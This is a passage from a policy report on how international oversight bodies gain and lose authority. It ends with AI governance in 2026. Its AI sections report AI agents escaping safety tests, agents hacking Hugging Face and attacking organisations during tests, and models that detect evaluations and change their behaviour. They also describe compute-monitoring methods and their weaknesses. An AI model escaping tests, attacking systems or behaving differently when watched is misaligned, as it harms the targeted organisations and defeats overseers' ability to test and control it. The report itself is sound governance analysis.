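| ECOWAS court | The Gambia's proposals, 2009 | Same powers; three states left in 2025 | Working for 12 states |
| IAEA | Iraq's hidden programme, 1991 | Wider access under the 1997 protocol | Shut out of Iran's bombed sites |
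| European Court of Auditors | Adverse opinions with few consequences | EU institution since 1993 | Still issuing adverse opinions on EU spending |
| ICAO audits | None on this scale | From voluntary to mandatory; more results public | Monitors all members |
| FATF | Resentment of its first blacklist, 2000–06 | Open-ended mandate since 2019 | Standards cover more than 200 economies |

### Five claims about authority

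According to many accounts, oversight bodies build authority by taking easy cases before hard ones. The EU Court of Justice fits this pattern well, since it established its boldest early doctrine in a dispute over a small electricity bill. Aviation audits also fit, since governments accepted them while the results were still mostly confidential. The SADC Tribunal did the opposite, confronting a president over land in its first major case. The Appellate Body fits worst, because it ruled against Europe's banana rules in its third year and still gained authority quickly, partly because GATT panels had already spent four decades getting governments used to trade rulings. A body without such a predecessor cannot count on gaining authority if it starts with hard cases.

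A second claim is that allies inside states or markets matter more than formal powers. National judges did more for the Luxembourg court's authority than any treaty article, and banks made the FATF's lists expensive to ignore. The claim fits the IAEA worst, because no litigant or company can open a military site to its inspectors, and its legal powers largely determine what they may see. Allies also better explain how bodies gain authority than how they survive an attack. More than 130 governments want to fill the Appellate Body's seats, and SADC's justice ministers backed the Tribunal, but this support did not keep either body working. The ECOWAS court was safer than either because its judges stay in office until they are replaced.

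The other three claims are only that something can happen, so a single example proves each one. Asking when it happens is more useful.

Failures led to wider powers for the IAEA after Iraq and to aviation audits after an airliner ran out of fuel over New York. In both cases, the governments that had to grant the new powers were alarmed by the danger and could blame gaps in the rules. The SADC Tribunal fits this pattern least. When it could not make Zimbabwe obey, the other leaders cut its powers, since several feared similar rulings against their own governments. A failure seems to widen a body's powers only if governments want that body to succeed next time.

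A body's appointment rule puts it at more risk than the importance of any one member does. The United States, an indispensable member, disabled a body at the WTO, but Zimbabwe, which was hardly indispensable to southern Africa, did the same with a veto over appointments. A member's importance explains least about the ICJ, which became busier after the United States defied it over Nicaragua. No single government can keep the ICJ's seats empty, because judges need only majorities in the General Assembly and the Security Council.

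Authority can also return after a body loses it. The ICJ recovered much of its business about two decades after 1966, and the ILO's Committee of Experts may be starting to recover now. The ICJ kept its judges and budget while states stayed away, so it was ready to hear cases when they came back. The SADC Tribunal, which has not worked normally since 2010, is again the worst fit. It has no judges, so it cannot win back support by deciding cases well.

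### How often international organisations die

Ten bodies are too few to test these claims properly, and they are not a random sample. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) covers 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had ceased to exist. These had lasted 23 years on average, and about half had lasted less than 20. Successors replaced 61, members dissolved 58, and 48 fell into disuse.

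She then used a survival model, which estimates how different features raise or lower the risk of death at any given time. Global organisations survived better than regional ones, and technical or scientific organisations survived better than economic ones. In the model's main estimate, each additional member was associated with a risk about 3 per cent lower. This doesn't prove that adding members protects an organisation, because successful organisations also attract members. Courts appeared somewhat more likely to die than economic organisations, but there were too few courts to rule out chance.

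The 39 per cent figure probably understates the risk for oversight bodies. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out temporary tribunals and bodies that belong to or were set up by another organisation. Her method would therefore count SADC and the WTO as alive and miss what happened to their courts. She cites an earlier study, covering 1981 to 1992, in which such bodies died at a significantly higher rate than their parent organisations.

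Many organisations also survive without doing much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) examined international economic organisations since 1950 and rated about 52 per cent as alive and functioning, 10 per cent as essentially dead and nearly 38 per cent as "zombies", which still exist but do little. Organisations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats could attract talented staff and make policy independently. In a later policy brief, Gray recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past to help tell a temporary slump from a lasting decline. By that standard, the SADC Tribunal declined sharply after 2010, although its founding treaty is still in force.

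### Why studying survivors misleads

People who study how organisations last usually look at the ones that survived, but those that did not may have had the same features. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data on the First World War, 31 of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914 survived the war and its aftermath, so a study of the survivors alone would miss the other 16.

| Feature in 1914 | 31 survivors | 16 that died |
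|---|---|---|
| Average age | 23 years | 22 years |
| Average number of members | 14 | 7 |
| Technical organisations | 17 | 2 |

Age does not explain which organisations survived the war. The survivors had two decades of experience, but the organisations that did not survive were almost as old. The two groups did differ in size and technical work, though something else might explain why some survived.

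The ten bodies above have the same bias, because they leave out most of the courts that governments set up and then hardly used. Seven of the ten still do their original work without a major loss of access or powers, which makes international oversight bodies look more successful than they are. If many of the missing courts also began cautiously and sought support from national judges, then caution and allies are not enough to secure authority. The column on years to wider acceptance is biased too, because a body that never gains acceptance has no number to enter. The median for the successful bodies therefore cannot be used to predict how long a new body will wait for acceptance, or whether it will gain it.

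### When members leave

Governments leave international organisations less often than the news suggests. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations. The yearly number has not risen recently. Governments carried out about 10 per cent of their threats to leave, and about half of those that left came back.

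One interpretation is that most withdrawals are a form of bargaining. A government is more likely to leave if its preferences have moved away from those of other members, or if its power is declining and it expects to have less leverage later. Nationalism and populism explain some cases but don't predict withdrawal in general.

Exits also rarely kill an organisation. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) applied survival models to 532 organisations from 1909 onwards. Withdrawals in general made no clear difference to the risk of death, even when several members left. Losing founding members raised the risk, but organisations that lost economically powerful members were more likely to survive, perhaps because the departures prompted reforms or left the remaining members more united. A single exit can still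 be fatal if the organisation cannot do its work without that member. Germany left the river commissions for the Elbe and the Oder in 1936, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) notes that neither met again, though nobody formally dissolved them.

Studies disagree about whether governments leave powerful organisations more often, as one would expect if they resent being overseen. von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawals from it. In their 2024 article, they also cite Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, who found more withdrawals from organisations with higher authority, and Dijkstra and Ghassim, who found no relationship.

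Part of the difficulty is measuring authority. The best-known measure, by the political scientists Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and their colleagues, covers 76 organisations from 1950 to 2010. It scores their written rules on two scales. Delegation is how far members let an independent secretariat or court prepare decisions and settle disputes. Pooling is how far members give up their individual vetoes and decide by majority. The distinction helps describe the WTO, whose members delegated a great deal to the Appellate Body but never pooled the power to appoint its judges. But both scales measure formal authority. The WTO's scores would hardly have changed when the Appellate Body lost its quorum, because the written rules stayed the same.

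Withdrawal figures similarly omit two of the most successful attacks on international courts. The United States disabled the Appellate Body and Zimbabwe disabled the SADC Tribunal, but both states remained members of the parent organisations.

### The American withdrawals of 2026

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation to which the United States belonged (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Exit from International Organizations*, 2025). On 7 January 2026 he announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, a longer list than any government had issued before. About half of the bodies were part of the UN.

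The list is less sweeping than its length implies, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful of them are on the list, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Most of the other non-UN entries are forums, coalitions and funds. Some of the UN bodies don't have states as members, so the United States has no membership to give up. One of these is the UN University, which published von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's analysis and so has a stake in the matter.

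The United States did not announce that it would leave the UN or the World Bank, where it has a veto or the largest vote. It also did not announce exits from the IAEA, ICAO or the WTO. It has left the World Health Organization, and its exit from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, takes effect on 31 December 2026. It has left UNESCO twice before, and returned after about 20 years the first time and five years the second. If the pattern holds, some of the 2026 exits will be temporary too, but that does little to help a small body that loses a large part of its budget in the meantime.

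### The International Criminal Court: sanctions and exits

The International Criminal Court (ICC) faces pressure both from the United States, a powerful country that has never joined, and from its own members. *International Courts and Selective Restraint in Times of Backlash* (Yildiz and Yüksel, 2025) recounts how twelve Republican senators sent the prosecutor a letter threatening him and his family in 2024, when he was preparing to seek an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. He requested the warrant anyway, and the judges issued it that November.

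In February 2025 Trump authorised sanctions on the Court's officials, and by the end of the year they covered eight judges and three prosecutors. Sanctions freeze any assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with the person named. Foreign banks and technology companies also avoid anyone on an American sanctions list, and judges living in Europe have described losing credit cards and online accounts. The FATF gets its influence through much the same mechanism, but here a government used it against an international court. The sanctions cannot change the Court's powers, but they make it personally risky for a judge to use them.

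Four governments announced in 2025 that they were leaving the International Criminal Court. Hungary did so in April, as it welcomed Netanyahu to Budapest instead of arresting him, and gave formal notice on 2 June, which set its departure for a year later. In September the military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger declared that they were leaving with immediate effect, although the Court's founding treaty requires a year's notice. All four governments disliked the Court's work or expected to, but none had a veto over its judges or budget, so they could only remove themselves.

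Leaving does not erase a member's past obligations either. The Philippines left in 2019, while the Court was examining killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs. The Court kept its jurisdiction over killings committed while the country was a member. In March 2025 the Philippine authorities arrested Duterte and sent him to The Hague, where he faces charges over those killings. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, had fallen out with the Duterte family, and the Court got custody of Duterte only when the Philippine government had its own reasons to hand him over.

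South Africa's case is a reason to be cautious about predicting an oversight body's collapse. In 2016 South Africa announced that it would leave the International Criminal Court, and some observers asked whether the Court was finished. A South African court then held that the government needed parliament's approval to leave, and the government withdrew its notice.

### Did the European Court of Human Rights soften under criticism?

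A court under attack can also protect itself by giving way. From the mid-2000s, ministers, legislators and judges in several European countries accused the European Court of Human Rights of going too far, especially in cases about asylum, terrorism suspects and criminal defendants. Governments held reform conferences between 2010 and 2018, and in the Brighton Declaration of 2012 and later statements they signalled that the Court should defer to them more.

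It is hard to tell whether the Court responded, because it has never openly overturned a precedent in a government's favour. In *Walking Back Human Rights in Europe*, Helfer and Voeten (2022) looked for hidden reversals by reading every separate opinion attached to nearly 400 judgments of the Grand Chamber, the Court's 17-judge top panel, from 1999 to 2018. They counted the opinions in which judges claimed that the majority had quietly abandoned earlier case law to favour the government. Such opinions accompanied 24 per cent of judgments in 1999–2005 and 40 per cent in 2012–2018. The increase remained after they took account of how difficult or contested the cases were.

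Helfer and Voeten acknowledge that dissenting judges have reasons to exaggerate, and they treat the trend as suggestive evidence from a well-informed group. Accusing the Court of betraying precedent sharpens a judge's argument and may invite new cases. Stone Sweet, Sandholtz and Andenas (2021), in *Dissenting Opinions and Rights Protection in the European Court*, disputed Helfer and Voeten's account of how the reform conferences had affected the Court, and Helfer and Voeten (2021) replied in *Walking Back Dissents on the European Court of Human Rights*. The figures show that more of the Court's judges believed, or were willing to say, that it was retreating, but they cannot establish that those judges were right.

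In *Backlash and Judicial Restraint*, Stiansen and Voeten (2020) studied the outcomes of cases. They argued that the Court has reason to appease established democracies because it depends on their support, and found that those which had criticised it at the conferences later received fewer judgments against them. They also found that some governments had recently appointed more deferential judges. These findings call for different remedies, because judges who yield to pressure may stop yielding when it eases, while a deferential judge stays for a full term.

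Yildiz and Yüksel asked whether the Court gives way on particular subjects. They chose the ban on torture and inhuman treatment as a hard test, because it allows no exceptions and the Court normally gives governments little leeway on it. They divided the Court's rulings on the ban from 1967 to 2023 into 17 kinds of obligation. At the conferences, governments had singled out only one of these, the duty not to send people to countries where they risk such treatment. Sweden, Slovakia, Turkey and Russia objected to the Court's role in asylum and migration cases at Izmir in 2011. The researchers also recorded which governments had filed arguments in other countries' cases, excluding governments that opposed the accused state.

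The study found more restraint on subjects that governments had marked as sensitive, especially where several complaints had come through both channels. States with a strong record on the rule of law seemed to benefit more when they intervened repeatedly. Governments that complained at the conferences gained no more from the restraint than others did. Stiansen and Voeten found that critics did better, but the two studies cover different sets of cases, so both effects could exist.

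The Court does not always yield to such pressure. In January 2011 it ruled against Belgium and Greece over the treatment of an asylum seeker, although Britain and the Netherlands had argued against a strict approach. Two months later, however, it reversed its 2009 ruling on crucifixes in Italian classrooms. Seven judges had unanimously found a violation in 2009, when no other state took part in the case. Ten governments then supported Italy before the Grand Chamber, which found no violation. Some of the judges later named pressure from member states as one factor in the change.

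The Court has outlasted these conflicts, so any study of how organisations end would count it as a survivor. If it lasted partly by ruling more leniently towards governments in asylum cases, people facing deportation were among those harmed, and no count of dissolved organisations or state withdrawals would include them.

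## The international AI bodies of 2026 and the authority they have

Governments campaigned against the European Court of Human Rights because its judgments ordered them to do things they disliked. No international AI body is in that position yet, because most of them cannot order anyone to do anything. Calls for oversight grew louder in the summer of 2026, after AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from safety tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that Anthropic said its Claude model had attacked three organisations during tests.

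The table is current as of early December 2026. The European Commission is listed last because it is a supranational regulator backed by binding law, though that law covers only companies that operate in the EU.

| Body | Members | What it can do | Access to information | Authority in fact so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Publish yearly assessments and shorter briefs | Existing research | Untested, because nobody has to respond |
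| UN Global Dialogue | UN member states | Discuss AI policy once a year | Whatever participants bring | Too little evidence |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | Promote cooperation | None reported | Too new to judge |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch in 2024 | Share methods and run joint tests | Whatever companies give each institute | None visible for the network itself |
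| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments | Talk, and warn each other | Whatever each side chooses to share | None, because it checks nobody |
| European Commission | The EU's executive | Demand information, test models, impose fines | A legal right to documents and incident reports | Narrow |

### The UN's scientists

The General Assembly appointed the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Its members serve in a personal capacity. Guterres told them at their first meeting that they were to be independent of every government, every company and the UN (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

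The Panel synthesises existing research and does not test models. It has no right to see a model before release or to question a company about an accident, so its members know roughly what other well-read scientists know.

Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he compares the AI Panel with the UN's climate panel. The climate panel takes six or seven years over each round of reports and lets governments approve the summaries. The AI Panel reports every year and needs no government's approval. Developing countries had wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding it, but richer ones refused. Working without government approval makes the Panel faster and harder to censor. It also means that no government has endorsed the findings, so governments can disown them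 more easily than a climate summary they have approved.

Oweke also doubts that the Panel can stay independent of the industry, because four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel, so they adopted a vague founding resolution without specifying how the Panel would get its rules of procedure.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July, about four months after it first met. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. It adds that policymakers need evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The report went to the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum, which El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.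 The second session is due in New York in May 2027.

In September the Panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway issued a declaration calling for humans to keep control of AI. Both events appear in Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Diplomats usually settle such texts well in advance, so the warning probably did not prompt the declaration.

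The test of authority is hard to apply to the Panel because nobody has a duty to answer it or open records to it, which leaves no compliance to measure. A government citing the Panel's findings when it changes a law would be better evidence.

### A new organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. The signatories included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). China had proposed the organisation a year earlier (Gokce, 2026).

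WAICO will have a higher legal status than the Financial Action Task Force, which has no treaty. WAICO's broad stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentions no power to inspect or investigate, and no duty on members or companies to supply information. Several leading AI developers are Chinese, so WAICO could in principle learn things about them that the UN Panel cannot, but only if Beijing allowed it.

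UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which gave WAICO some diplomatic recognition. It has not yet issued a finding for anyone to accept or reject. Treaty organisations usually begin work only after enough signatories have ratified the agreement, so WAICO may produce nothing for some time.

### Britain's institute and the American block

National bodies know the most about unreleased models. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most powerful models. The institute belongs to an international network of similar institutes, which began work in November 2024. The members compare methods and test some models together, but the network has no treaty and cannot require a company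 to hand over a model. It depends on each institute's own arrangements with companies.

Britain's arrangements failed in September 2026. The Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had judged them secure. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, the latest version of one of its most powerful models, or explain why. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

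The institute had no legal right to the models, so the British government had no legal remedy and lobbied instead. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the reversal the next day. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

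North Korea kept nuclear inspectors out to protect its own sites, whereas the AI companies had been willing to let British officials test their models until the US government stopped them. The companies' earlier cooperation had looked like acceptance of the British institute's authority, but when the two governments disagreed, Anthropic followed the American one. By Alter and colleagues' test, such voluntary access does not amount to authority, because the companies recognised no obligation to give it. The whole network of institutes has the same weakness, since the US government can cut off every foreign institute's access to most of the leading American developers at once.

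### The European Commission's first requests

The European Commission has a legal right to information. The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Companies with the most capable models must monitor them after release, report serious incidents and have outside experts test them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its annual sales.

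The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests. The Office asked the largest companies how they used outside testers and monitored models already on the market. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had escaped from tests, and on 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions.

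Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained the November questions to journalists in Lisbon. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had answered the first requests and filed incident reports as the law requires. The Commission still lacked an overall picture and wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. It had learned of some from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. Companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed, even when the law requires them to report.

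Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies before the end of the year or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Some news outlets had already described the October requests as an investigation.

A formal case would raise the question of whether the AI Act applies to the escapes, because the companies were still testing the agents and some lawyers think the Act covers only models on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out of the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (from Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Bloomberg's sources suggested treating the escapes instead as a failure to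 assess risks during internal research. The companies have a reasonable argument, because the Act exempts some research, but a rule that ignored every escape from a test would miss the incidents that alarmed governments most. If a company challenged a fine, the EU's judges would have to decide.

The Commission has at least narrow authority. Both companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, reported incidents and answered questions, which amounts to recognising a duty and acting on it. Mätzler, a lawyer, is already drawing lessons from the requests for other companies, and one sign of intermediate authority is that lawyers take a body into account when advising clients. But one article is limited evidence, and answering a letter is easy for a company. How companies respond to a fine, or to an order to withdraw a popular model, would show much more about whether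 they accept the Commission's authority.

Such an order could also prompt the American government to intervene, since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. If he asked American companies to withhold information from Brussels, as his administration did with London, they would have to either refuse their own government or risk a fine.

### Washington and Beijing open a channel

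The United States and China have set up something much more limited. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to create a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

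On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries to use the next talks to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, and to establish the direct channel (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He did not say whether the channel was working yet (VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026)).

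A week later there was still no public information about who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side had to do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites the analyst Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

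Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The official Chinese version was vaguer. Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

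VOA found no written statement from the talks that included the military agreement. Trump also told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, according to the Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. Taiwan's United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the dialogue. A published threshold for alerts, or even the name of an office that receives them, would be the first solid evidence that the channel exists in practice.

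Even a channel that worked perfectly would not be an oversight body. If AI agents from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American hospital's computers, Beijing could use the channel to explain that it was an accident, which might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But Beijing would decide whether to report the break-in and what to say about it. No inspector could check the explanation, no agreed standard would determine whether the laboratory had been careless, and nobody would publish a finding. Prompt and honest alerts would show that the two governments were keeping a promise to each other, but not that either accepted a third party's authority.

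### A proposal for something stronger

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the well-known AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body to deal with AI models capable of cyberattacks. The body would set standards for containing such models and keep a register of serious incidents, which would eventually become public. The scientists also wanted developers to keep the most advanced models cut off from outside networks at first, under independent oversight (CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*).

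They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. The month before, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed a White House safety accord that has no formal means of enforcement.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to humanity's existence. His argument is a serious objection to the more alarming interpretations but a weaker one to this proposal, because containment standards and incident registers are ordinary responses to engineering failures.

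The number of famous supporters is also less informative than it looks, because warnings from Bengio, the UN Panel and the expert group that advises the European Commission are not fully independent. Bengio sits on both bodies.

Virkkunen had told Reuters days before the letter that the AI Act was sufficient to handle rogue AI systems. Her remarks in Lisbon a month later make that harder to accept, since the Commission learned from the press about the kind of incidents a shared register would record. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has gone further than the EU by suggesting an international "technology stability board" that would regulate testing and release and collect incident reports (BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants his country to be an "honest broker" for one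 set of global principles and plans to make this the main focus of its G20 presidency (LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*).

China says that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. A foreign ministry spokesperson repeated this when a reporter asked whether the dialogue with the United States was enough, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The position requires little of China at present, because no UN body can examine a Chinese model. It would mean more if Beijing offered to let outside testers examine its models.

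Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", though he has also said of AI that "we have to watch it". His administration's September request to OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that it wants governments to test models before release, as long as the American government goes first. On 22 September, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked for more than his administration had, telling the UN Security Council that they wanted common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

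## How an AI oversight body could gain authority

Governments that want international oversight of AI have not agreed on what an overseer would do. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former OECD official, describes the initiative led by Finland and Norway as a proposal for mandatory risk assessments and an international agency. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* describes it more cautiously, as a call to explore whether the world needs a new institution. Most of the debate is about four designs, each of which relies on different people to act on its findings.

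### Four designs

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an agency like the IAEA that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a much stricter version. States would declare their large clusters of AI chips and accept continuous checks on them, to prevent anyone from secretly training a powerful model. A technical body would choose and update the methods for these checks. If it decided that no available method gave enough assurance, the state would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or remote monitoring would confirm that they stayed off. This rule would prevent a state from leaving inspectors in doubt for years, as North Korea did with the IAEA, but only if the government obeyed it when it least wanted to.

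Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers to build an agency in stages. The existing network of AI safety institutes would first test models together, then agree on safeguards, monitor compliance and finally try out inspections of data centres. Countries that did not comply could not import advanced chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's 2025 proposal for a faster timetable, in which the United States and China would start negotiating immediately so that a first version of a UN agency exists by 2028.

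Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, propose a second design, in which an international organisation certifies countries whose regulators enforce agreed minimum standards. Each regulator would license large training projects, the companies that run them and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Foreign inspectors would not need to enter a company's laboratory, which makes the plan easier for governments that fear losing secrets to accept.

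A scientific body such as the UN's AI panel needs the fewest powers, because it only has to persuade people that its assessments are sound. Its findings matter if regulators or judges use them.

Industry has offered a fourth design. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) that the model is FINRA, the private organisation that polices American brokers. FINRA gets much of its authority from the state, because American law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join it and a federal regulator supervises it. Without such a law, an AI version would have no authority over a company that resigned.

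| Design | Source of authority | Who acts on a finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of companies and computing sites | A state's consent, backed by other states | A governing board, then other governments | A state can close the door |
| Certification of national regulators | Access to markets and chips | Customs and trade officials, chip suppliers | Weak against states with large home markets |
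| Scientific assessment | Expertise and independence | Anyone who finds it convincing | Nobody has to respond |
| Industry self-regulation | Membership rules and reputation | The companies themselves | Companies can resign |

Some evidence supports the second design's reliance on trade. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* summarises research by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties have often failed to achieve their aims, except in trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms were the main feature that negotiators could change to make a treaty more effective. But trade treaties may also work because both sides gain from them. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts trade, where governments exchange concessions, with disarmament, where one state's breach endangers all the others,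 so independent inspection is common. AI has features of both, because a country loses sales if others shut out its products and can also be harmed by an escaped agent built elsewhere.

### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of those also stress its limits, including the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed of AI development, the role of private companies and the lack of agreement about the danger. In October 2026 the Russian scholar Vadim Kozyulin told Lenta.ru that such an agency was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

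The deepest difference between nuclear and AI oversight is that AI has no material to count. The IAEA's accounting works because removing plutonium from a building leaves less of it there. A thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so inspectors who check it would find nothing missing. Running a copy also takes much less computing power than training the model did, so the copy can be run in places that no one would have thought to declare to inspectors.

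Advanced chips are the closest substitute. Belfield notes that many steps in making them depend on one to three companies worldwide, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. An overseer could therefore keep a register of who owns the chips, but it would be harder to know what the owners do with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 possible mechanisms by how close they are to use.

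| Mechanism | Readiness | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now | Each company sees only its own customers |
| Electricity use | Usable now for rough detection | Weather models and other scientific work also use a lot of power |
| Software that recognises AI training | Usable now if the customer cooperates | Nobody has tested it properly against evasion |
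| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Near term | A customer can split work between providers |
| Meters built into chips | Needs research | No working prototypes |

The software in the third row was right 95 per cent of the time in tests, but most of its alarms could still be false if few jobs are misdeclared. Suppose customers declare 1,000 large jobs as ordinary computing, and 20 of them are really AI training. If the software errs 5 per cent of the time in either direction, it flags 19 of the 20, but also 49 of the other 980. Nearly three-quarters of those 68 alarms are false, and inspectors have to investigate all of them.

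Ansari cites an estimate that chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. If work had begun in April 2026, when the paper appeared, the meters would be widespread enough between late 2031 and 2034. By then, more countries may make advanced chips, and researchers may need fewer of them. Until meters exist, regulators mostly rely on the computing figures that companies report.

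Even an inspector with full access may misjudge an AI model. Inspecting plutonium does not change its weight, but Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent AI models can detect a test and change their behaviour. He argues that opening the records then no longer solves the problem, because the overseer cannot independently evaluate them. Rost alone made the ratings behind his wider comparison, and he concedes that his sample cannot separate the effect of capable AI from that of weak institutions, but his point about tests does not depend on those ratings.

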